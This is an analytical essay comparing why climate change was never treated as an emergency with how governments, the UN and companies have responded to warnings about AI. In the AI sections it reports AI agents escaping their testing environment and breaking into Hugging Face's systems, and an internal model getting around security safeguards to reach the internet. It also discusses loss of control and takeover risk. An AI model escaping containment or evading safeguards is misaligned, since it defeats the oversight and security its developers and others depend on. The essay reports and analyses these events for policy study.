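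Other researchers trace the obstacles to how states understand themselves and time. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers resist disarmament partly because they need a stable sense of who they are. McLaren and Corry make a similar point about ways of life that depend on fossil fuels. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out, whereas policymakers treat global threats as permanent. Corry would call some of this behaviour risk management, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov count it as part of a failure.

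In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) also proposed a remedy, a security policy that would protect humankind. He warned that national security thinking could make dangers to humanity worse. Hobson and Corry reply that "humanity" hides large differences in who causes these dangers and who suffers from them. Whoever speaks for humanity also decides what protecting it requires. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite could pursue the interests of powerful states and call them everyone's. As an example of where this might lead, they cite a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which they read as involving worldwide surveillance and policing before any crime is committed.

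Sears had similar doubts. Belfield quotes him calling his own work "guilty of papering-over difference". The objection also affects his explanation of failure. India opposed the 2021 draft mainly because of who would decide, so it could have voted no even if it believed that climate change endangered humanity. Some of the resistance that looks like putting the nation above humanity may therefore have been distrust of those who claimed to speak for humanity. Several island states, whose survival is most clearly at stake, still wanted the Council involved. Maertens quotes the delegate of Mauritius, who in 2019 called it "the appropriate platform" for dealing with the threat.

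### Leaders who expect to pay for it

Leaders may also avoid emergency measures because they expect voters to punish them for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work McDonald discusses, argued that Americans expected action against terrorism, but not action on climate change, to benefit them soon and at an acceptable cost. In polls, most Americans call climate change a major threat but rank it low among policy priorities. Australians ranked it as the most pressing threat to their country's interests in 2019, but McDonald notes that their concern tends to fall when a government promises to act.

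In December 2018, Macron's government cancelled a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests by the "yellow vests". Fifteen months later, Macron ordered a Covid-19 lockdown. The lockdown was far more disruptive than the tax, so leaders do not simply avoid the measures that burden voters most. People could see what the lockdown was for and hoped to benefit from it within weeks, whereas a French fuel tax would hardly affect warming even decades later. Leaders' fear of voters is therefore probably part of how slow harm discourages exceptional measures, rather than a separate cause.

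If this explanation is right, leaders will use emergency language when it carries little risk for them, and emergency powers when the benefits come quickly or the burden falls on other people. Biden called climate change an emergency but avoided the legal step that might have raised fuel prices. Trump promised cheaper energy when he declared an emergency, and electricity customers may end up paying for the Campbell plant. Laws against disruptive protest burden a small and often unpopular group.

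Fear of losing his own next election cannot explain why Biden did not declare a climate emergency in his last months in office, because he had no more campaigns to fight after the November 2024 election. He may have expected the courts or his successor to cancel a declaration, and Trump did revoke many of his orders within days of taking office. Leaders may also exaggerate the danger from voters, at least over ordinary climate policies, which had majority support in every country in Vlasceanu and colleagues' experiment.

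### Which explanations the record can separate

| Explanation | What it predicts | Supporting fact | Contrary fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskification | Long-term planning within ordinary law | The Pentagon surveyed its sites for vulnerability | Talk of terrorist risk led to war |
| Climatization | The subject survives defeats and climate experts gain influence | Mission mandates mentioned climate after the 2021 veto | American agencies dropped the subject in 2025 |
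| No enemy | Exceptional measures only against someone who intends harm | The war on terror | COVID-19 lockdowns |
| Slow harm | Sudden disasters lead to stronger measures | COVID-19 lockdowns | Floods and fires have changed little |
| Costly remedy | Less resistance as clean energy gets cheaper | The ozone treaty | The American government pays companies to abandon wind farms |
| Ideology | Policy changes with the party in power | The American reversal of 2025 | Blair's government also took no exceptional measures |
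| Great-power rivalry | Agreement when the great powers feel secure | Russia's veto in 2021 | India's objection concerned who decides |
| Reluctance | Leaders act when others pay or the benefits come soon | Biden avoided a declaration that might have raised fuel prices | He still made none after the 2024 election |

Several of these explanations can be true together. Climate harm is slow, so the benefits of acting are distant, while the remedies are expensive immediately. Both give leaders a reason to hesitate. Rivalry is mainly between states, so it can add to these domestic obstacles. If each obstacle is strong enough by itself, removing one would not produce exceptional measures. If Russia had been friendlier, the 2021 resolution might have passed, but the Council would have received a report rather than taken exceptional measures, and Biden would still have worried about petrol prices.

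The explanations disagree mainly about whether anything failed. Corry's riskification account fits institutions such as the Pentagon, which wanted plans and got them. It fits the campaigners of 2016 less well, because they asked for something like wartime mobilisation and mostly got council action plans. The sponsors of the 2021 draft asked only for planning and a report, and Russia vetoed even that, so the veto needs another explanation even if riskification describes what the Pentagon did.

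Climate change has lacked an enemy, done its harm slowly and been costly to remedy throughout the period, so its record alone cannot show which of these explains the absence of exceptional measures. The comparison with COVID-19 weakens the argument about enemies, and the ozone treaty suggests that a cheap remedy makes exceptional measures less necessary. To learn how much rivalry matters, researchers would need a slow danger, costly to remedy, that arose when the great powers trusted one another. The closest case is the 1990s, when governments negotiated treaties but took no exceptional measures against climate change. This is some evidence that rivalry was not the main obstacle, although scientists were less certain about the danger then and fewer people were calling it an emergency.

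## What has happened so far when AI is called a threat or an emergency

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and politicians have warned about AI in some of the places where people had warned about climate change, including the UN Security Council, the General Assembly and the US Senate. This makes AI a useful comparison, but researchers cannot use it to measure the effect of great-power rivalry, because the United States and China were already competing to build it when people began to call it a threat to humanity.

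### AI at the Security Council

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, sixteen years after convening its first on climate change. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, said AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China warned against letting AI become a "runaway horse", and the United States against using it to censor or repress people.

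The United States itself convened the next formal meeting on 19 December 2024, which had 19 speakers, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). In September 2025, South Korea made AI the main event of its month as president. Between formal meetings, members discussed AI in informal Arria-formula sessions, which had also kept the climate debate going. Albania and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, held one in December 2023 on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

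The starkest warnings came at a UN Security Council meeting that France convened on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the Council that AI managed poorly "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of "an unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone, according to Arab News. He also called for governments to license the most advanced AI, as Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

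These speeches were attempts at macrosecuritization, since the speakers presented humanity as the thing under threat and asked the great powers to protect it. The speeches were unusual because Amodei and Altman build the technology they were warning about. Unlike the campaigners whose appeals Floyd calls "securitizing requests", the two men can act on the threat themselves, at least within their own companies.

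Amodei's requests to governments were less drastic than his warning. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify what models can do, and international reporting of serious incidents. The sponsors of the 2021 climate draft had similarly combined strong language with requests for analysis and a report.

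The five permanent members did not line up as they had on climate.

| Member | Vote on the 2021 climate draft | Position on AI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | For | No new global structure; countries should share best practice |
| China | Abstained | Better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders |
| United Kingdom | For | A single set of global standards, pursued through the G20 |
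| France | For | An international framework to regulate AI |
| Russia | Against (veto) | Leave the subject to specialised forums that work by consensus |

Russia's argument had changed least. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said Western states were over-represented on the Council and might use it to entrench their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America would hardly be heard. He wanted a separate UN body to discuss cyberattacks that use AI, and a group of government experts in Geneva to continue its work on autonomous weapons. Earlier in September, that group had agreed on a report that included a working definition of such weapons. According to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, he also called it counterproductive to look at AI only in terms of risk. When Russia and India voted against the climate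 draft, they had made much the same complaints about who would decide.

The United States had changed its position the most and, as with climate, the change came with a new president. Its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the 2024 meeting, but in 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He wanted the Council to help countries build their own expertise rather than pursue global regulation, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

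Arias's theory is that states move an issue to wherever they gain control over it. This fits the American position on AI better than it fitted Russia's climate veto. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, so it can already influence the technology more than any other state. If the Security Council took charge, the United States would have to share that influence with four other governments that have a veto. The theory fits Britain less well. Britain has a permanent seat on the Council, but its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of the G20, a group of large economies whose decisions are not binding.

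None of these reports on the September 2026 meeting mentions a vote or an agreed text. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) says the 2025 debate was meant to give states "a platform" to exchange views, and it lists no outcome. The Council could have agreed on a statement without much publicity, but a binding resolution on AI would have been major news, so the Council has most likely done no more than discuss AI. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but that nobody had excluded it yet.

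### Trump and the "12 years"

The day before that meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. In support, he claimed that the people now predicting that AI will kill everyone had once given the world 12 years to live because of global warming. He added that the planet had been cooling and that nobody had died.

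An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News corrected Trump the same day. It traced the number to the 2018 UN climate report, which warned that extreme weather would become more dangerous and said that less pollution could prevent 100 million premature deaths, but did not predict that everyone would die. The world has warmed by 0.45°C in the past 12 years, according to American government data. Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* also calls his claim about climate change false.

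Eight years after the 2018 report, the Associated Press repeated a milder version of the "12 years" claim while correcting it. It wrote that the report had said warming would pass 1.5°C in 12 years, but the report gave a range of 2030 to 2052 for reaching that level.

Trump had a point about some of the people. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked every government to declare a climate emergency in 2020, and he opened the 2026 session by calling for more oversight of AI. Miliband warned about both dangers in New York that month. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who helped spread the "12 years" claim in 2019, has proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres with Senator Bernie Sanders. But Bengio, Amodei and Altman are known for their work on AI, and their warnings do not depend on anything campaigners said about the climate. An exaggeration about one danger is also not evidence of how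 serious another is.

Asayama, Hulme and their colleagues had warned that people might grow cynical once 2030 passed without a visible disaster. Trump used the deadline four years before it expired, in a version the scientists never gave. Careless wording did real harm here, but the speech is not evidence that the "12 years" changed anyone's mind, including his. He had called climate change a hoax for years, and he gave a different reason for rejecting controls on AI, which was that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and intended to stay there.

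He did not deny that AI carries risks, saying "we have to be careful" and that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticised both leaders. He thought Guterres, who had spoken of "killer robots", had turned the subject into a science-fiction film, while Trump had turned it into "a nonissue". Hoffmann considered it more useful to debate which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control.

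### Sanders's "national emergency"

Sanders made his speech on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026. Only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), so the speech had no effect under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders asked Congress to pass a law on AI rather than asking for emergency powers, although in 2021 he had introduced a bill that would have required President Biden to use such powers on climate. The obvious reason for the difference is that Trump now holds those powers and opposes restrictions on AI.

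The bill goes much further than anything Congress has considered on climate. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements. It would also permanently ban "superintelligence", which it defines as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Courts could break up companies that violated the law and send their executives to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

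Even so, a law that Congress passes in the normal way is not an exceptional measure on the three-rung scale. Floyd might disagree, because she counts a new law as exceptional if only the threat makes it permissible. Either way, the bill is still only a proposal.

Sanders supported his case with recent events, including disruptions to air travel, banking and email and an outage of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. He quoted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. He also cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Climate campaigners could point to floods and fires, but seldom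 to so many events in a single year that people could trace to one cause. It is less clear from the speech how many of these disruptions AI caused.

Sanders's evidence of public support was mostly about data centres. In a Gallup poll, 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and in November's elections voters passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict them, according to Giella, in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. People can object to a data centre because of noise, water or electricity bills without worrying about extinction. A Politico poll is more relevant, since it found that about two thirds of Americans thought there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But the experiments on wording suggest that people give up little by agreeing with an alarming statement, and a ban would deprive them of whatever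 benefits they expect from better AI.

TechRadar raises two practical objections. Regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence, and an American ban without an enforceable international agreement might help companies elsewhere. Sanders acknowledges that the fears may turn out to be misplaced but says he "would rather be safe than sorry". This argument for precaution does not address the worry about other countries.

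He intends to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when he will have a Senate majority behind him. That majority has not yet voted on the bill, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill if it passed. Outside Congress, the researcher Katja Grace has proposed an emergency campaign on AI called Firebell.

### What governments and companies have done

Much of the alarm in the second half of 2026 followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators could name the company whose agents were responsible, whereas nobody could definitively blame climate change for a particular flood.

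People could cite the break-in as a reason for tighter controls on AI or for looser ones. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that "we were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI". His company had used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American ones were more restricted.

The main measures taken so far differ in how unusual they are and in whom they protect.

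| Measure | Rung reached | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Changed routine | Humanity, by giving all states the same evidence |
| Delays and waiting periods at AI companies | Changed routine | Humanity, by the companies' own account, and their technology from theft |
| White House accord with AI companies | Changed routine, if the signatories keep to it | The public, without giving up the American lead |
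| US–China channel for reporting AI incidents | Changed routine | The national security of both countries |
| Limits on exports of AI chips to China | Changed routine, close to exceptional | The American lead |
| Orders that keep old power plants open | Exceptional | Electricity supply, partly for AI data centres |

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, in 2025. Like the IPCC on climate, the panel informs governments without binding them, which is a common role for an international body. Because it belongs to the Assembly, it also avoids the objection that India and Russia raised about the Security Council.

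Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a week after he had rejected global controls. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so it will have a practical effect only if the companies do what they signed. It still shows that Trump will accept some oversight when Americans run it and it does not slow them down.

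The channel with China came out of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month. Before the visit, the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, welcomes the steps the White House has since taken to set up a hotline. The channel is compatible with a race, because rivals can agree to report accidents without agreeing to slow development, but it is the only measure in the table that the two leading AI powers adopted together.

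Chip export controls are the measure that most directly protects a national lead in AI. They did not result from the warnings about extinction, since the United States imposed its first broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, seven months before researchers and company heads signed the statement on extinction. The controls rest on ordinary American export law, but international trade rules generally forbid export bans except on security grounds, which brings the controls close to the top rung. Some people who fear for humanity also support them. Amodei wants them to continue alongside safety rules at home, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

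The power plant orders, which the Energy Department came to justify partly by the growth of AI data centres, are the only clear use of emergency law in connection with AI. They have helped supply the industry with electricity, and nobody has yet used emergency law to restrain AI.

### The delays announced on 30 November

The company delays come nearest to what the warnings called for. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive first stage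 of building a model, from November to at least January. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company, including his own, to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

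The wider law Amodei proposes would let regulators block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. It would stop models that pass certain ability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety, rather than set a fixed cap on computing power. Amodei does not suggest values for the thresholds. He presents Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

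Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. Sanders would not allow such increases. OpenAI also said that its September pause had hurt it competitively, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

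Anthropic's delay would count as securitization by Floyd's test, because the company changed its behaviour and cited the threat as the reason. Dozens of engineers moved from improving models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But the delay is not an exceptional measure, because a company is free to postpone its own project. Smaller research projects have also continued during the delay.

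Sceptics doubt how much changed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. It adds that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, with the stated purpose of protecting the model from theft. The company had first sold shares to the public eleven days before the essay, and had released new models ten days before that. The blogger still believes something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

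The prospectus also matters because the delay serves several purposes. Protecting a model from theft keeps it from criminals and hostile states, which benefits everyone, but it also protects Anthropic's business and the American lead over China. It is therefore hard to tell how long the delay would have been if Anthropic had considered only the danger to humanity.

Some people who share Amodei's fears think he asks for too little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home would not be enough. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks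 failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. The two disagree mainly about how long the safety work would take and whether China would accept a deal. If the work takes a year or two, a modest domestic slowdown might be enough. If it takes ten years, a six-week delay makes almost no difference, except to show that companies are willing to slow down at all.

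### Whether alarm encourages violence

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had earlier told the makers of a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race", and had written a manifesto listing heads of AI companies to kill. Abrams (2026) argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that talk of catastrophe makes such attacks more likely, because people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and find extreme acts easier to justify.

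The Copenhagen School made a similar argument about governments, but a private person who believes survival is at stake can set ordinary rules aside without an audience's agreement.

Abrams supports the claim with several other cases. The Zizians, a cult-like group whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity, have links to six deaths. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", spent nearly 20 years sending bombs because he thought industrial society was heading for disaster. She also draws a parallel with the Islamic State and with white supremacists who want to hasten the collapse of society.

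These cases make it plausible that a belief in catastrophe influenced some attackers, especially in their choice of targets. They are weak evidence on whether public warnings increase violence overall, because Abrams selected people who were violent and then looked at what they believed, and the belief is also common among people who never hurt anyone. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans thought they were living in the end times. If two thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, as the Politico poll found, then most attackers would probably hold that view even if it had no effect on violence.

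Kaczynski's case also complicates the argument, because he began his attacks in 1978, long before company heads warned about AI. Some people may be drawn to violence first and find a cause afterwards. To find out whether warnings lead to attacks, researchers would need to compare attackers with similar people who heard the same warnings, or check whether attacks rise and fall with alarming coverage. With so few attacks, even a careful study might not find an effect, though a small one would still matter to the people on the suspect's list.

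Abrams asks AI companies to describe the risks factually and without "doomerism", not to hide them, and quotes Amodei's own call for a "sober, fact-based" discussion. Her advice about tone is sensible, but it does not settle how to report an estimate that is frightening however calmly it is given, such as Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. If Hinton believes this estimate, leaving it out would make his account less factual.

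## Which lessons from climate carry over to AI, and which do not

In 2023, the writer Erik Hoel advised people worried about AI to copy climate activists, whose methods he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, which quotes him, credits the climate movement with uniting many different groups, partly by connecting local harms such as traffic pollution to the long-term danger. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* draws nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that "panic is not a good strategy" and that people should patiently build organisations and relationships with those in power, because they will be dealing with AI's dangers for years.

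The climate record partly supports both. Councils declared emergencies in large numbers only after the protests of spring 2019, but Britain's carbon budgets, which are much harder to reverse, are set under an ordinary act of Parliament.

### What others have inferred

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, lists five mistakes of the climate movement. Campaigners treated 1.5°C as a cliff edge, neglected adaptation, wrote off China, relied on facts and fear to persuade people, and assumed that a big enough crisis would force governments to act. On the last point the essay follows the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change requires a crisis to coincide with a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. By this account AI had its crisis in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and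 it has plenty of policy proposals, but no broad movement. The November votes against data centres may be the start of one.

The lesson about China is harder to apply to AI. China resisted binding climate targets for years but has done more for the climate than many campaigners expected, because it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. But Chinese companies made money from solar panels, while a limit on AI training would require China to give up something valuable.

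Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate* dismisses the UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its preliminary report on 1 July, as "almost certainly useless". The panel copies the IPCC, and global emissions have risen by more than half since the IPCC's first report in 1990. The article concludes that campaigners should stand for office themselves instead of trying to influence governments. Rising emissions show that scientific reports were not enough, but not that they had no effect, because nobody knows how much countries would have emitted without them. Winning office was not enough either, since Biden agreed with the campaigners and still did not declare a climate emergency.

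Securitization scholars have asked what kind of language leads to good policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts by government bodies, experts and newspapers. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3 per cent of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.6 per cent militarisation. In a 2019 National Security Commission on AI report that mentions China 696 times, the shares were 3.3 per cent for regulation and 10.7 per cent for militarisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the executive order's approach, which treats AI as a risk to manage through ordinary rules, because they argue it makes lasting international cooperation easier.

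The counts are reasonable evidence of how different institutions talk, but not of which kind of talk works better. An order that sets rules will naturally mention regulation. Managing AI as a risk also did not make the policy last, since Trump revoked Biden's order, along with the climate orders, on his first day back in office.

Their more useful contribution is to distinguish measures that need securitization from those that don't. Requiring companies to report large training runs resembles what regulators already ask of drug makers and airlines. But registering and controlling every AI system above a certain ability would probably require people to accept AI as a security threat first.

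Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made the best-known case for national security language in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He argued that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must build it before China. The reply *Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's thesis to him. It counts 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in his essay, and warns that he is promoting the story that has defeated cooperation in the past. Once leaders believe national survival depends on AI, they may race even if nobody is close behind, much as the United States continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb programme had failed.

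Aschenbrenner defends seeking a lead in AI on the grounds that a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making its systems safe, while a country one or two months ahead could not. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a government with such a lead would use it to be cautious. Climate change offers almost no evidence on this, because no country gained a decisive military advantage by emitting more than its rivals.

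Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that national measures sometimes protect everyone. If the United States makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the same safeguards also help keep the models from terrorists. Sears's two stories can therefore support the same policy, though they may conflict over whether to slow AI development.

### The two problems compared

| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI |
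|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Billions of emitters | A handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two states |
| Supply | Many countries produce coal, oil and gas | One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips |
| Speed | 0.45°C of warming in the past 12 years | Leading researchers expect decisive changes within a few years, or even one |
| Scientific agreement | Very high on the cause | Low on how likely a catastrophe is |
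| Visible harm | Floods and heatwaves, hard to blame on one emitter | A break-in that investigators traced to one company's agents |
| Who pays for restraint | Almost everyone who uses fuel | First companies and investors, then people who would have benefited |
| Armed forces | Glad to save fuel if it costs no fighting power | Want more AI, and soon |

The first two rows favour action on AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI may be easier to deal with than climate change because few companies are involved. But it also quotes researchers at GovAI, a research institute, who warn that controlling what companies build gets harder as more of them can build it. The advantage may therefore be temporary. Governments also don't necessarily control an industry just because it is concentrated. Coal power stations are large, few and easy to find, and governments could have closed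 them at any time.

The speed of climate change is hard to compare with that of AI risk, because thermometers have recorded the warming while most of the danger from AI is still a forecast. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that the most striking difference between the two problems is that people understand the effects of advanced AI less well.

Experts also disagree about AI's dangers far more than climate scientists disagree about warming. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, puts the median view in a survey of AI researchers at "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". In the 2023 edition of that survey, the median was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question, and the questions covered permanent disempowerment as well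 as extinction. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks talk of an AI takeover is overblown and that the bigger danger is a few organisations controlling AI. A 5 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment would still justify a great deal of precaution, but it leaves opponents more room to argue against precaution than the IPCC's findings did.

An AI company's warning about its own product is usually weaker evidence of danger than an oil company's would have been. Oil companies had every reason to play down the danger, whereas Steffen (2026), in *Is AI digital coal?*, argues that some AI insiders gain from worst-case scenarios because these make their products and expertise look more important. Steffen asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps. The exception is when an AI company gives something up at the same time as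 it issues the warning, as Anthropic says it did in November.

Limits on AI would at first disrupt ordinary people's lives less than limits on fuel. If companies stopped training new models tomorrow, everyone could keep using the existing ones, whereas a government that restricts petrol takes away something people use every day. The losses would fall on a few companies that have a lot at stake and the money to resist. In his December speech, Sanders spoke of "hundreds of millions of dollars" in campaign contributions and lobbying by technology companies, as The New Republic reported. Over time, people would also miss out on medicines and other benefits that better AI might have brought.

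### Armed forces that want the technology

The American armed forces could support climate policy with little sacrifice, because saving fuel also helped them fight. AI is different because the armed forces want the technology that advocates hope to restrain.

Pentagon officials have opposed slowing AI development under presidents of both parties, whereas the department's climate policy changed with the president. In May 2023, two months after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under Biden, answered the idea with "No", as Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*. In September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for a slower pace, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's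 *Pentagon Official*. Troy Meink, the air force secretary, called AI a race that the United States cannot lose, as Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* reported.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, points out that the memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" only in passing, in a sentence about replacing software components quickly. Officials who take a race for granted when they write procurement rules no longer have to argue that there is one. Hegseth has also announced a new four-star command for autonomous and robotic systems, according to cash.ch's *Hegseth*.

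Stanley said that perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI before it introduced its own platform, GenAI.mil, and that up to 2 million a week do now. Much of this use is probably for office work, which existing models can do, so the number doesn't show that the armed forces need more powerful ones. Use in combat is better evidence of military value. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through a system made by Palantir during Operation Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Even in combat, a halt to training would leave the current tools in place, but the Pentagon would lose the chance to stay ahead of China.

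Officers have reasons to want safer AI. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, citing CNN, describes an intelligence report that an analyst produced with a chatbot in the spring. The report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and troops were preparing to board the ship before officials discovered the error. The incident is an argument for checking AI's work and setting clearer rules on its use. It's a weaker argument for stopping development, since an officer might conclude that a better model would not have made the mistake.

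States have given up military technology before. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the United States ended its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. But these weapons are hard to control on a battlefield and the country already had nuclear weapons, so it lost less than it would by giving up AI, which is useful for planning, logistics, intelligence and cyberattacks.

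The Pentagon has already punished a company for limiting how its AI could be used. The department demanded the right to any lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* reports that the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and had its products removed from national security systems, and that the company's efforts to overturn the ban have had mixed results.

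The advice to win over the generals carries over badly to AI. CNA's retired officers asked their former colleagues to plan for floods and save fuel, but officers who wanted to stop the training of models more capable than any that exist would have to ask their colleagues to forgo an advantage over China. The military exemption from the Kyoto Protocol does carry over as a precedent. If governments ever limit AI training, the armed forces will probably ask for an exemption too. It would matter more than Kyoto's, because a single exempt project could build the kind of system the limit was meant to prevent.

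### Asking a president to halt training

Suppose that advocates ask an American president to declare a national emergency and order companies to stop frontier training until regulators have set safety rules. The president could declare the emergency quickly, but would then need a statute that allows the order, and none is an obvious fit. The international economic powers require a threat largely from abroad, so they suit chip exports better than a training run in Texas, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for increasing production. A judge who read the law as narrowly as the court in the Campbell case might well block the order. Congress could pass a law instead, but Sanders's bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to Gioino.

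Each explanation of the climate outcome predicts a somewhat different response.

| Explanation | Predicted response to the request |
|---|---|
| Riskification | Officials offer testing and reporting rules, and training continues |
| Climatization | AI experts gain influence in security institutions, and training continues |
| No enemy | The president acts, but against China |
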